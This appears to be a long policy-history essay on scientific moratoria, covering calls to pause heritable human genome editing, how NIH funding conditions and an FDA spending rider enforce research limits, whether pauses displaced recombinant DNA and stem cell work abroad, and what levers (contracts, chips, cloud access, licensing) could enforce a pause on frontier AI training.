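In *Nature* on 13 March 2019, Lander and 17 co-signatories from seven countries called for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The signatories included Berg and two CRISPR pioneers, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang. *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) and *One Week Later* (Center for Genetics and Society) describe how the moratorium would work.

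1. Governments would pledge to allow no clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years.
2. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it first gave public notice and spent about two years on consultation and debate.
3. It would have to justify the use and show that its own society broadly supported it.
4. Scientists would pledge not to begin without national approval, and to report any unsanctioned attempt they learned of.

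Laboratory research on embryos could continue, as could treatments that edit a patient's non-reproductive cells. The signatories considered a treaty ban too rigid. The pledges would be voluntary, and Lander said countries could enforce them "by international opprobrium".

The reporting pledge addressed an obvious failure, since at least six scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans and kept them confidential at his request. But the Spanish geneticist Lluis Montoliu pointed out that none of those who knew had signed the proposal.

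Francis Collins, NIH's director, wanted an international moratorium to start immediately. In the Royal Society's *Statement on call for moratorium on clinical uses of heritable genome editing* (2019), the presidents of the two US academies and the Royal Society shared the signatories' concerns but did not endorse a moratorium, although some news reports counted them as supporters. The presidents announced an international commission to define criteria for judging proposed trials.

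### Objections and replies

Baltimore and Berg had organised Asilomar together but disagreed about this proposal. Baltimore agreed that heritable editing was not yet safe or medically justified, but he saw no need for a moratorium and thought the signatories were reducing the issue to "one of semantics". Alta Charo, a bioethicist who had co-chaired the academies' 2017 committee, likewise saw "only a dictionary" between the new proposal and the earlier statements, according to Science News' *Geneticists push for a 5-year global ban on gene-edited babies*. Berg conceded that the difference was mostly in wording, but replied that if everyone thought the practice irresponsible, they should say plainly that nobody should do it.

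Charo's claim was nearly right about the 2015 statement, which, like the new proposal, required a societal consensus. It was less accurate about her own committee's report, which allowed a regulator to approve a trial without that consensus. The new proposal also asked governments to commit publicly, whereas the summit organisers had mostly advised scientists.

Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, objected that national laws already amounted to a global ban and feared that a formal moratorium would cost researchers funding. Lander agreed that something like a moratorium existed. He said the argument over the word "moratorium" was "boring" and wanted countries to discuss what should come next.

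Other critics doubted that a moratorium would stop anyone. BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* quotes the objection that He Jiankui had acted secretly and against a clear consensus, so another statement would not have deterred him. Russ Altman of Stanford replied that a scientist who broke an explicit moratorium would find it harder to get shelter anywhere. That might deter someone who wanted a career afterwards. He Jiankui may have been such a person, since Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes* reports that he had expected a much warmer reception than he got.

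Doudna declined to sign because she thought the time for a moratorium had passed. She wanted international requirements with known penalties, such as losing research funding, a laboratory and the chance to publish. This seems the most useful of the criticisms because, before the 2018 experiment, scientists had called such work irresponsible but nobody had specified the consequences for doing it anyway.

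Robert Lechler, president of Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences, supported the existing prohibition but thought any fixed period would be "largely arbitrary", according to the Academy's *President's reaction*. The signatories had proposed five years to allow time to build an international framework, which is a reason for a delay but not for that particular length.

Others wanted a permanent ban. Marcy Darnovsky, who led the American advocacy group Center for Genetics and Society, considered heritable editing unsafe, unnecessary and socially dangerous. The theologian Hille Haker objected that this moratorium decided the outcome in advance, which she said a moratorium should not do.

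### Commissions, guidelines and a moratorium that never began

The academies' commission had members from ten countries and reported in 2020. It made 11 recommendations on how clinical use might develop and how regulators should supervise it, but did not endorse the five-year moratorium.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had also set up a committee after the scandal. The Transmitter's *Prominent scientists call ban heritable human gene editing* reports that in March 2019 the committee proposed an international registry of editing studies and asked journals to refuse to publish unregistered ones. The committee's final framework, WHO's *Human genome editing* (2021), discusses tools such as ethics review, training, and cooperation with publishers and conference organisers. A government could use these either to prohibit heritable editing or to regulate it.

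The International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable genome editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted" in its 2021 guidelines. The organisers of the Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing, held in London in March 2023, still considered it unacceptable for the time being. They also called the prices of gene-editing treatments for existing patients unsustainable.

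Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, argue that neither a moratorium nor ordinary law is likely to work. They would rather have researchers and clinicians develop a consensus that changes with the evidence. Many of He Jiankui's colleagues kept quiet about his work, which counts against relying on the profession in this way.

Governments never adopted the five-year moratorium, but some writers now believe it took effect. *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos should not be subject to overly stringent restrictions*, an article by a medical ethicist, describes a "5-year international moratorium" that followed the scandal and replies to colleagues who believed it was about to expire.

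### The ten-year call and the companies

On 27 May 2025 three organisations representing gene- and cell-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium. They included the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired in 2015, and the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT). Bruce Levine, a past president of the ISCT, said scientists lacked the tools to make heritable editing safe and would not have them for at least ten years. That is a reason for the ten-year period, but it is a forecast about a fast-moving field.

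According to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the organisations wanted governments to strengthen legal prohibitions, besides seeking pledges. They also proposed denying academic and financial rewards to anyone doing unsanctioned work, and restricting access to the equipment and materials. Doudna had asked for similar measures in 2019. The organisations have an interest in preventing such work, because their members sell or develop treatments that a scandal over edited babies could damage. That interest also gives them a reason to keep watching after public attention fades.

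By that autumn, American start-ups, including Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, had said they were working on embryo editing. In ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, the three organisations criticised "commercial efforts to normalize" the practice without naming a company. They asked regulators, funders and journals not to recognise such efforts, and governments to prevent medical tourism.

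They also wanted safety data from several generations of monkeys before anyone tried the technique in people. Macaques take about four years to mature, so three generations could take more than ten years. The November statement said heritable editing must remain off limits until its conditions were met, so the moratorium could last much longer than the May announcement suggests.

In June 2026 a preprint from Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University brought heritable genome editing closer to use. Tangermann's *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (2026) reports that the team edited human embryos at the one-cell stage. Editing this early could in principle put the same change in every cell of the body. The team used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human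 embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that base editing often works better than earlier CRISPR methods and that doctors used it in 2025 to treat a baby with a potentially lethal disorder.

Egli said that scientists like him supply data and then let others take over the discussion. The stem-cell biologist Paul Knoepfler disagreed in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026). He wanted scientists to be deeply involved in the discussion. He also renewed his call for at least a temporary moratorium on heritable editing, but did not want to ban laboratory work like Egli's.

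Bioethicists have continued to debate heritable editing. Writing in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson asked for enforceable international rules, according to the local news report *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). In November, Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argued that new ways of reversing an edit undermine the case for prohibition, as described in *Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical Barriers in Human Genetics* (2026). Reversal would answer the 2015 summit statement's concern that changes would be hard to remove from the population, but it would do less for a child already harmed by a faulty edit.

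### What has held, and why

The only publicly known births from edited embryos are the three in China. Nobody inspects the world's fertility clinics for edited embryos, so a secret case is possible, but the norm against heritable editing seems to have held well for more than a decade.

The most complete count of national rules is a 2020 survey of 106 countries by Françoise Baylis and colleagues. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing* reports that the survey found relevant policies in 96 countries. According to Zou and colleagues, 70 of the 96 had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. Some of the 70 had only guidelines, not binding laws. About a third of the countries surveyed had no outright prohibition.

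South Africa seemed for a while to be moving towards permitting heritable genome editing. Its 2024 research guidelines included a section favourable to the practice, but its ethics council withdrew the section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision on whether to allow it. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that still no country's law explicitly permits the practice.

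Most of this law did not result from the calls. A European convention had restricted heritable changes since 1997, China's guidelines dated from 2003, and Ishii had counted the 29 bans before the first *Nature* article appeared. China's new criminal offence followed He Jiankui's experiment, and there is little sign that the Lander proposal prompted it.

A Russian case suggests that official permission matters more than appeals from colleagues. In June 2019, three months after the Lander proposal, the biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to implant edited embryos, according to Discover's *NIH Director on Human Gene Editing*. He first wanted to edit CCR5, as He Jiankui had, and then chose a gene linked to deafness. The proposal evidently had not dissuaded him, but Zou and colleagues write that he did not go ahead because he lacked approval from the Russian authorities.

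Technical problems have probably done as much as the law to limit heritable genome editing. An edit may reach only some of an embryo's cells. Doctors can test a few cells but cannot check them all without destroying the embryo, and they cannot reliably rule out unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA.

Few couples need the technique, either. When both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, each embryo has a 75 percent chance of escaping the disease, and a clinic can test the embryos and choose an unaffected one. If the couple has four embryos, the chance that all four are affected is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 percent. A medical moratorium therefore does patients very little harm at present. That would change if companies found a market among parents who wanted to choose other traits, although most such traits depend on so many genes that nobody knows which to edit.

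The calls have had some influence. More than 100 Chinese scientists denounced He Jiankui's experiment within a day or so, and he lost his laboratory, his funding and his ability to publish. His critics could hold him to the standard agreed in the 2015 statement. China's national guidelines of July 2024 call clinical research on heritable editing "irresponsible" and require solutions to the safety problems and a broad social consensus before anyone reconsiders. These terms repeat the summit's almost word for word, so the 2015 statement has influenced official rules more clearly than the proposal that insisted on the word "moratorium", which the statement avoided.

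Heritable genome editing has never worked well, so it is hard to say how much the norm against it would restrain people if it did. Nearly all the calls for a moratorium permit laboratory research, which is gradually solving the technical problems that have made the practice easy to renounce. If that research succeeds, restraint will depend more on prohibitions, which vary greatly in strength between countries.

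## Research funding as the means of enforcement

The federal rules on recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research relied on universities' dependence on research funding and did not make any experiment illegal. Few American universities can ignore a research funder, though a fertility clinic that lives on patients' fees can. Scientists followed the rules partly because NIH could cut off their funding, and partly, as the National Library of Medicine points out, from professional obligation and because they were used to taking guidance from NIH committees.

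### How a grant condition works

A laboratory must follow the NIH Guidelines because its institution has accepted funding on that condition. NIH (2026) and NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* describe the current procedure, which has five steps.

1. NIH makes compliance with the Guidelines a term of the award.
2. The institution sets up a biosafety committee, registers it with NIH and reports any changes in its membership each year.
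3. The committee reviews planned experiments and checks that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate.
4. The institution reports serious accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately.
5. If someone breaks the rules, NIH can suspend, limit or end funding for the project and for other recombinant DNA research at the institution. It can also require its own approval in advance for every such project there.

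The last step gives a university a strong reason to supervise its scientists, since a breach in one laboratory can cause the others to lose their grants. NIH therefore doesn't need inspectors in every building. However, it usually learns of a breach only if the institution or someone else reports it.

The July 2026 policy on high-risk biology also uses funding to enforce its rules, but on harsher terms. The U.S. government wants every life-science award to state that compliance is material to its decision to pay. That is the language of the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, so an institution that knowingly makes a false certification could face a fraud claim as well as lose its grants. Officials may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's.

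### Why the rules reached some private money

The condition applies to the institution as well as the funded project. Under the Guidelines, a university that takes any NIH money for recombinant DNA research must apply the rules to all such research it conducts or sponsors, regardless of who funds it. NIH (2002) reminded universities that this included privately funded projects.

If a drug company pays a professor to do a recombinant DNA experiment at a university that receives NIH grants, NIH cannot take away the company's money, but it can withdraw its own from other recombinant DNA work on the campus. If the company does the same experiment in its own building and has no NIH funding, NIH has nothing to withdraw, though the company may still choose to follow the rules.

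The Guidelines apply more narrowly abroad, covering research that NIH supports and some human trials of materials developed with its money, but not a foreign institution's other work.

NIH proposed a broader policy in August 2026. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the policy would cover natural pathogens and toxins as well as modified organisms, and would apply to relevant research at any institution that receives any NIH funding. Each institution would need NIH to approve a written promise to comply, which would last up to four years. Companies without NIH funding would still only be encouraged to follow it.

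The July 2026 policy has the same gap. The U.S. government admits in a footnote that stopping dangerous gain-of-function research at all American organisations would require a new law. Until then, it warns institutions without federal funding that ignoring the policy may hurt their chances of receiving federal money later. That will worry a start-up that hopes for a federal contract, but not a company that never intends to apply for one.

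### San Francisco, 1977

In January 1977 NIH's advisory committee approved pBR322, a new plasmid for carrying DNA into bacteria, but scientists could not use it until NIH's director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, heard about the approval third-hand by telephone and used the plasmid to copy the rat insulin gene.

In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for the US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan accepts that the violation began as a misunderstanding. But Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified, and he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after his department head had talked to NIH's deputy director. He then repeated the work with a carrier that NIH certified in April. The laboratory's directors announced their success at a press conference in May without mentioning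 the violation.

A reporter for *Science* broke the story in September. The Senate held hearings, and the university and NIH investigated and took "no further action". There was a case for leniency, because pBR322 was safer than the carrier that Ullrich used instead, and NIH certified it that July. But the investigations were not very thorough, and in 1995 a federal judge deciding a patent dispute over the gene relied on facts that neither had uncovered. The university was appealing the ruling when Cook-Deegan wrote.

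The risk of losing NIH's support probably had some effect, since the researchers destroyed their bacteria even though this set them back at least a month in a very competitive race. But the risk did not make them stop as soon as they knew of the problem.

Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who had broken no rules, fared worse. He had helped write the Guidelines but openly called the dangers imaginary. Soon after the San Francisco story appeared, an environmental group discovered that NIH had no signed agreement on file for his experiments. His recombinant DNA grants were on hold for five months before investigators cleared him. Checking for a missing form is easier than finding out what happened in a laboratory, so a system based on paperwork can easily punish the wrong person.

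### Martin Cline, 1980

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wanted to treat inherited blood diseases by putting working genes into patients' cells. A UCLA committee had spent a year considering his plan for a sickle-cell trial. In July 1980, without waiting for its decision, he treated two patients who had another blood disease, thalassaemia, one in Israel and one in Italy. An Israeli committee had approved an experiment that did not involve recombinant DNA, but Cline used recombinant DNA because he thought it was more likely to work, and told the Israeli doctors afterwards.

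He had paid for the experiments with non-federal university money, although NIH had supported the early stages. The rules still applied because UCLA had accepted them for all its research. NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*, and put conditions on the others. He had to get NIH's approval before starting any new human trial or recombinant DNA project, and reviewers of his future applications would see the report on his conduct.

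The grant Cline lost was for experiments on mice and had not begun when he went abroad. NIH punished him for forbidden research by taking away funding for permitted research, and the ability to do this gives a funder power over work it has not paid for. Cline complained that the penalty was too harsh, and one member of the NIH advisory council agreed, but the appeals board upheld it.

Cook-Deegan reports more damage, including the early end of several grants and Cline's resignation as head of his department. NIH did not notify UCLA of its decision until January 1982, 18 months after the experiments, so the punishment was not especially swift, although Cook-Deegan calls it "swift and fair". Cook-Deegan thinks Cline suffered most from the harm to his reputation. If so, the public finding against him may have deterred other scientists more than the lost money did.

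### EcoHealth Alliance and Wuhan

A university that wants to keep its grants can discipline its own staff, but NIH has much less control when a recipient passes money to a laboratory abroad through a subaward. EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, had a five-year NIH grant to study bat coronaviruses and sent about $160,000 a year to the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* is the fullest account of how NIH applied the 2014 pause to this work. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of the research, obtained the emails by suing NIH.

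In May 2016 EcoHealth told NIH that its Chinese partners had combined parts of different bat viruses related to SARS to make two new ones. The partners had made them the previous September, about eight months before NIH learned of them. EcoHealth wanted to test whether the new viruses could infect cells and mice, and to make similar combinations with MERS. NIH staff asked whether the pause applied. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's head, replied that it did not, because the viruses were only SARS-like and the main one had never been shown to infect people.

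NIH asked more than a dozen of its scientists for their views. One wrote that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered" and that the MERS work was riskier but had adequate safeguards. Several others said they had no concerns. One of them asked the next day whether any of the money was going to China, and learned that most of it was. On 7 July NIH let the experiments proceed on condition that the researchers stop and report at once if a virus grew ten times better than expected.

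EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant showed that one of the new viruses was much more infectious in mice with human genes than the virus it was based on. At times it exceeded NIH's limit. Steven Massey, a scientist who reviewed the emails for U.S. Right to Know, concluded that the researchers had apparently failed to stop and report as they had promised.

Ebright calls NIH's decision a clear violation of the pause, but Daszak and Fauci both told Congress that the experiments fell outside it. The failure to report is a separate matter, because the July 2016 condition applied even if the pause did not.

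The Department of Health and Human Services suspended the grant in 2024, citing EcoHealth's poor oversight in Wuhan and its failure to stop and report. In 2025 it debarred EcoHealth and Daszak, barring both from federal funds for at least five years. EcoHealth later dissolved. Debarment is a severe penalty for an organisation that depends on grants, but it came more than eight years after NIH approved the experiments. Until then NIH had relied on EcoHealth to report what was happening in Wuhan, although EcoHealth could lose its funding if it reported problems.

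### A spending rule that binds private firms

Congress can also control research by restricting what a regulator may spend money on. It does this with a rider, a provision attached to a government funding bill. Since fiscal year 2016, a rider has kept the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering trials of heritable genome editing.

A company that wants to test a new drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA and wait for the application to take effect. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of the rider in the House bill for fiscal 2027. It bars the FDA from using its funds to receive an application for research in which someone deliberately gives a human embryo a heritable genetic change, and it prevents any such application from taking effect.

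The rider binds private firms because they need the FDA's permission for a trial, whoever pays for it. In the mid-1990s Congress used another rider to bar NIH from funding research that creates or destroys human embryos. But private clinics did not need NIH's permission, so they could continue such research with patients' fees and donations. Congress's technology office had warned in 1988 that the government was giving up its most direct influence over in vitro fertilisation by refusing to fund research on it.

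The FDA rider has weaknesses too. Congress has to renew it every year, and while it is in force the FDA cannot review even a carefully designed trial. Newberger and colleagues add that this kind of research may not typically involve an FDA application. The rider would not stop a clinic that never applied. Officials would have to rely on whatever other laws they could enforce against it, and those might not reach a clinic abroad.

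### What could replace funding for frontier AI

Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so a condition on research grants would not bind the main developers. It could bind universities, but they do not train the most capable models. Investors could attach conditions to their funding, though most of them invest because they expect the company to advance.

A rider like the FDA's would not work by itself either, because federal law does not require a developer to get permission before a training run. If Congress stopped an agency from reviewing new models, developers could train them without a review.

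Governments could look for other things that developers need. None has been tested as a way to enforce an AI pause, so the comparison below is inference.

| What the government would control | How it could enforce a pause | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its own contracts | Buy only from developers that pause all covered training | Developers with no government business, or willing to give it up |
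| Chip supply | Block sales or exports to developers that keep training | Developers that already have enough chips, smugglers, and countries that make their own |
| Cloud access | Make providers refuse large training runs | Developers with their own data centres, and customers of foreign providers |
| Licences | Forbid large training runs without permission | Foreign developers, secret runs, and runs below the size that needs a licence |

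Contracts most resemble NIH grants, because the government could demand that a supplier follow the rules in all its work. But most AI companies depend much less on government money than medical schools do on NIH funding. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, $500 million of it from the government, would do better to give up its contracts than to accept a pause that cost it more than about 2.6 percent of its other revenue. The government may also need the company's models, which would make a threat to stop buying them less believable.

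Restrictions on chips can reach developers in other countries because only a few firms can make the most advanced chips. The restrictions would take effect slowly, since a developer could keep training on the chips it already had. They are therefore better suited to limiting growth over several years than to enforcing a six-month pause.

A cloud provider could cut off a training run much faster, and it already knows how much computing each customer buys. But a customer could divide a run among several providers to make it look smaller. Some of the largest providers, including Google, also develop frontier models. They would be enforcing the pause against their competitors while training their own models in data centres they control, so the government would need another way to check on them.

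A licensing requirement comes closest to the FDA's power, because it would apply regardless of how the developer raised its money or who owned the computers. Congress would first have to make it illegal to start a large training run without a licence. It could then impose a pause by telling the licensing agency not to accept applications, much as it did with heritable editing. Officials would still need a way to detect unlicensed runs. The law would also have to cover further training of existing models, because otherwise a developer could keep improving an old model without a new licence.

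## Did pauses move the work elsewhere?

Opponents of a pause often argue that it will only push the work into other countries or private companies. To show this, they would have to find work that moved because of a pause. France tested its first bomb during the moratorium of 1958–61, but it had its own weapons programme and would have tested anyway. The American start-ups that want to edit embryos rely on private money, but they did not take the work over from publicly funded laboratories, because NIH had refused to fund it.

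Suppose a country pauses 100 experiments a year, and the number abroad rises from 50 to 90. If the number abroad would have risen to 75 without the pause, the pause moved 15 experiments abroad and prevented the other 85. Counting the whole increase would give 40 experiments moved instead of 15. Nobody can observe the 75, so researchers have to estimate it from a similar field or country that had no pause.

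### Recombinant DNA and the move out of Cambridge

The seven-month moratorium of 1974–75 seems to have moved very little work elsewhere. The Berg letter addressed scientists everywhere, so there was no obvious place to take a forbidden experiment. Some of the effort probably went into related work that the letter allowed. Stern's history of the race to make insulin in bacteria, *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995), describes large advances in reading and synthesising DNA during the halt. The moratorium did not cause all of them, since Har Gobind Khorana's artificial gene at MIT took 24 researchers nine years and must have been started long before.

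The local moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts, caused at least one scientist to leave. Tom Maniatis had just become an assistant professor at Harvard when the city council voted for it in July 1976. He and his colleagues were ready to copy a mammalian gene in bacteria. "We had everything ready, and we couldn't do anything," he recalls in the Lasker Foundation's *Following a Different Track*. James Watson offered him space at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where his group of five copied the gene.

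Maniatis then received an offer from the California Institute of Technology. According to *Tom Maniatis*, a profile by his later department, Harvard MCB, he was reluctant to accept until he read in the newspaper that Cambridge had extended its moratorium. He stayed in California until 1981, although Cambridge let the research resume in February 1977. Harvard therefore lost about five years of his work to a seven-month local pause. The NIH Guidelines still applied to his work in California, where he had to build a special laboratory in which researchers changed their clothes and sterilised everything that went in or out.

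Few other researchers seem to have followed Maniatis. *Nobel Laureate Predicts Exodus Due to DNA Ban* (Mcginn, 1976) reported David Baltimore's prediction that many leading researchers would leave Cambridge unless the council lifted the ban. The chairman of Harvard's biology department replied that he knew of nobody who would, and by then the ban had directly affected only Maniatis. A Harvard historian suspected that Baltimore was trying to pressure the citizens' review board, which had not yet reported.

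Walter Gilbert, another Harvard biologist, kept working in the city. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that he had used MIT's P3 laboratory for a year while Harvard finished its own, and that his group's bacteria had made a form of rat insulin there.

The journalist Victor McElheny adds in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) that Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva while investors feared a patchwork of American regulations. This is weaker evidence than the Maniatis case, because Biogen was an international company from the start and might have chosen Geneva anyway.

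### The insulin team at Porton Down

The best-known case of work moving elsewhere came in 1978, after both moratoria had ended. Gilbert's group wanted to make bacteria produce human insulin. The NIH Guidelines required the highest containment level, P4, for experiments with natural human DNA, and the Cambridge ordinance forbade P4 work in the city. Very few laboratories met the standard, and most of those belonged to the military. Biogen therefore paid for Gilbert and three colleagues to spend a month at Porton Down, Britain's germ-warfare research centre.

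Accounts differ about why the team went to Britain. Chira (1978), in *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*, attributes the move to less stringent British regulations. The caption to the DNA Learning Center's interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* attributes it to a moratorium, but the scientists' moratorium had ended more than three years earlier. In the interview, Gilbert remembers a laboratory where people showered on the way in and out and kept gas masks ready. British rules may have been looser on paper, but the team needed a P4 laboratory that would let them in and does not seem to have gone to Britain to avoid precautions.

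The trip failed because a trace of dried rat DNA on the equipment had mixed with the human material before the team left. The scientists had copied the rat insulin gene again, and they discovered the contamination only after much of the work at Porton Down.

Two other teams were trying to make human insulin that summer, and both also changed their plans because of the NIH Guidelines.

| Team | Source of the insulin gene | Where it worked | Who paid | Result |
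|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilbert's group, Harvard | Natural human DNA | Porton Down, England | Biogen | Failed through contamination |
| Axel Ullrich, University of California, San Francisco | Natural human DNA | An Eli Lilly site in France | Eli Lilly, a drug company | Failed, partly through contamination |
| Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre | DNA made from chemicals | California | Genentech's investors | Made human insulin on 24 August 1978 |

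Stern describes the French containment rules as slightly looser than the American ones, so Ullrich's trip supports the claim that work moved elsewhere better than Gilbert's does. Genentech stayed in California and switched to synthetic DNA. The Guidelines did not cover copying synthetic DNA, so its scientists could work in a rented warehouse with minimal precautions. Yi reports that Arthur Riggs, who helped lead the City of Hope work, later said the recombinant DNA controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

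Genentech's method appears to have evaded the rules, but it also avoided much of the danger. Natural DNA might include hidden viral genes, while chemists who build a gene piece by piece know what is in it. The rules had pushed the work towards a safer technique, probably by accident.

Yi thinks someone else might have won the race if there had been no Asilomar conference. That is plausible, but Genentech had another advantage besides the rules. Stern points out that the company concentrated on a few commercial projects, while the university laboratories also had to train students and pursue wider scientific questions. He thinks Gilbert's group would have been much further from a saleable product even if the month at Porton Down had gone well.

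### Did private companies follow the rules?

The US government conceded in *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, a guide for patent applicants, that it could not make companies without federal funding follow the NIH Guidelines. It offered to process their patent applications faster if they certified that they were complying. Stanford also said it intended to require companies that licensed its recombinant DNA techniques to follow the Guidelines.

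In January 1980 NIH added a voluntary scheme for companies. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, a 1983 account by Talbot, an NIH official, reports that 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees. Some had also asked NIH to review plans to grow more than ten litres of modified bacteria, including for the large-scale production of insulin, growth hormone and interferon.

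These figures show that many companies wanted NIH's approval, but we can't calculate a compliance rate from them because Talbot does not say how many companies were doing such research. A company could also register a committee and then ignore its advice. NIH had substantially relaxed the Guidelines a year before the scheme began, making them much easier to follow, which probably also encouraged companies to sign up.

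Companies had commercial reasons to cooperate as well. Eli Lilly needed the Food and Drug Administration's approval to sell human insulin, and a reputation for carelessness could have made approval harder to get. According to the abstract of *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), work on the product began before federal guidelines for large-scale production existed, and the developers took steps to get it accepted.

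Some research moved to private companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Before Genentech made insulin, Riggs and the chemist Keiichi Itakura wanted to test their method by making somatostatin, a simpler hormone. NIH rejected their grant application because it saw too little practical use for the work, and Genentech funded it instead. A count of private recombinant DNA projects in 1977 would include this one, although no moratorium or safety rule had moved it.

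### Too few gain-of-function projects to measure

The Congressional Research Service's warning that gain-of-function research might move abroad was a prediction, made only a month into the 2014 funding pause. The pause did not drive the coronavirus experiments to Wuhan, although critics sometimes cite them as proof that the prediction came true. NIH had awarded EcoHealth's grant for that work before the pause and continued to fund it.

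Publication counts are unlikely to show whether the pause moved research to other countries, because after exemptions it stopped only 11 projects. If each would have produced two papers a year, the pause removed 22 papers a year from a literature on influenza, SARS and MERS that runs to thousands. Even if other countries had produced all 22 instead, nobody could have distinguished them from ordinary growth.

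In 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Understanding the Global Gain-of-Function Research Landscape*, a survey of papers from 2000 to 2022. The survey covers many kinds of experiments on pathogens, including ones that weaken them, so its national totals provide little evidence about the few projects that the 2014 pause stopped.

A better study would follow each of the 11 projects to find out whether foreign colleagues took it over, private donors funded it or the scientists turned to something else. Nobody seems to have published one, so the available data cannot show whether the 2014 pause displaced research. However, the pause stopped so little work that it could not have displaced much. The far wider pause that began in 2025 may eventually provide better evidence.

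### Stem cells, the best-measured case

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. These cells can grow into any tissue of the body, and scientists get them by destroying an embryo a few days old. Research on newer lines remained legal with other funding. The limits lasted until 2009 and are similar enough to a funding pause to be a useful comparison.

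In *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (2006), Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick counted papers on human embryonic stem cells by country. American groups produced about a third of the papers in 2002 and about a quarter in 2004. Many people took this decline as a sign that the United States was falling behind.

However, the number of American papers rose during those years. The American share fell because foreign output grew faster, which might have happened under any policy, since laboratories in Britain, Israel, South Korea and elsewhere were entering a new field. Both years also came after the policy began, so the comparison has no baseline.

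Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, who also wrote the insulin history, dealt with this problem in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted the papers from the United States and abroad that cited the field's founding papers. They did the same for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes discovered at about the same time but unaffected by the policy. If American scientists fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

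"Growing Stem Cells," a 2012 paper, estimated that American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after the United States limited federal funding in 2001. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it shrank afterwards. The recovery came mainly from scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

Stem cell scientists could find other money. At Harvard, Douglas Melton used private funds to create 17 new stem cell lines, which he announced in 2004 and shared with other laboratories. That November, California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research. Scientists at less wealthy universities had fewer alternatives, so the policy changed who did the research as well as how much was done.

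The study is good evidence that a funding restriction can slow research at home for a few years. It is weaker evidence that research moved abroad, because foreign papers were part of the comparison. Suppose American and foreign scientists would each have written 100 papers without the restriction. If the Americans wrote 62 and the foreigners still wrote 100, the Americans would be 38 percent behind, but no research would have moved abroad. If the Americans wrote 77 and the foreigners 123, the Americans would be about 37 percent behind, and the increase abroad would have fully offset the American drop. The headline estimate would be nearly the same in both cases, so it cannot show on its own whether research moved.

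The foreign collaborations suggest that some work moved abroad. An American researcher could leave the forbidden steps to a partner in another country and still publish the results. But the partner might have done the same research alone, so even a joint paper does not prove that the pause moved the work.

### Leaders and followers in AI

The usual claim about frontier AI is that China would take the lead if American companies paused. How soon that might happen depends partly on how far behind Chinese developers are, which is hard to measure. A developer can catch up on general benchmarks before it catches up on a particular dangerous skill, and comparisons of public models leave out unreleased ones.

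Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind American developers. If the American developers stopped for a year and the Chinese developers kept their present pace, the Chinese developers would end up nine months ahead. Most of that shift would not be displacement, because the Chinese companies would have made the same progress without the pause. But an American government worried about falling behind would still care about losing the lead.

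*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers as well. Chinese developers learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

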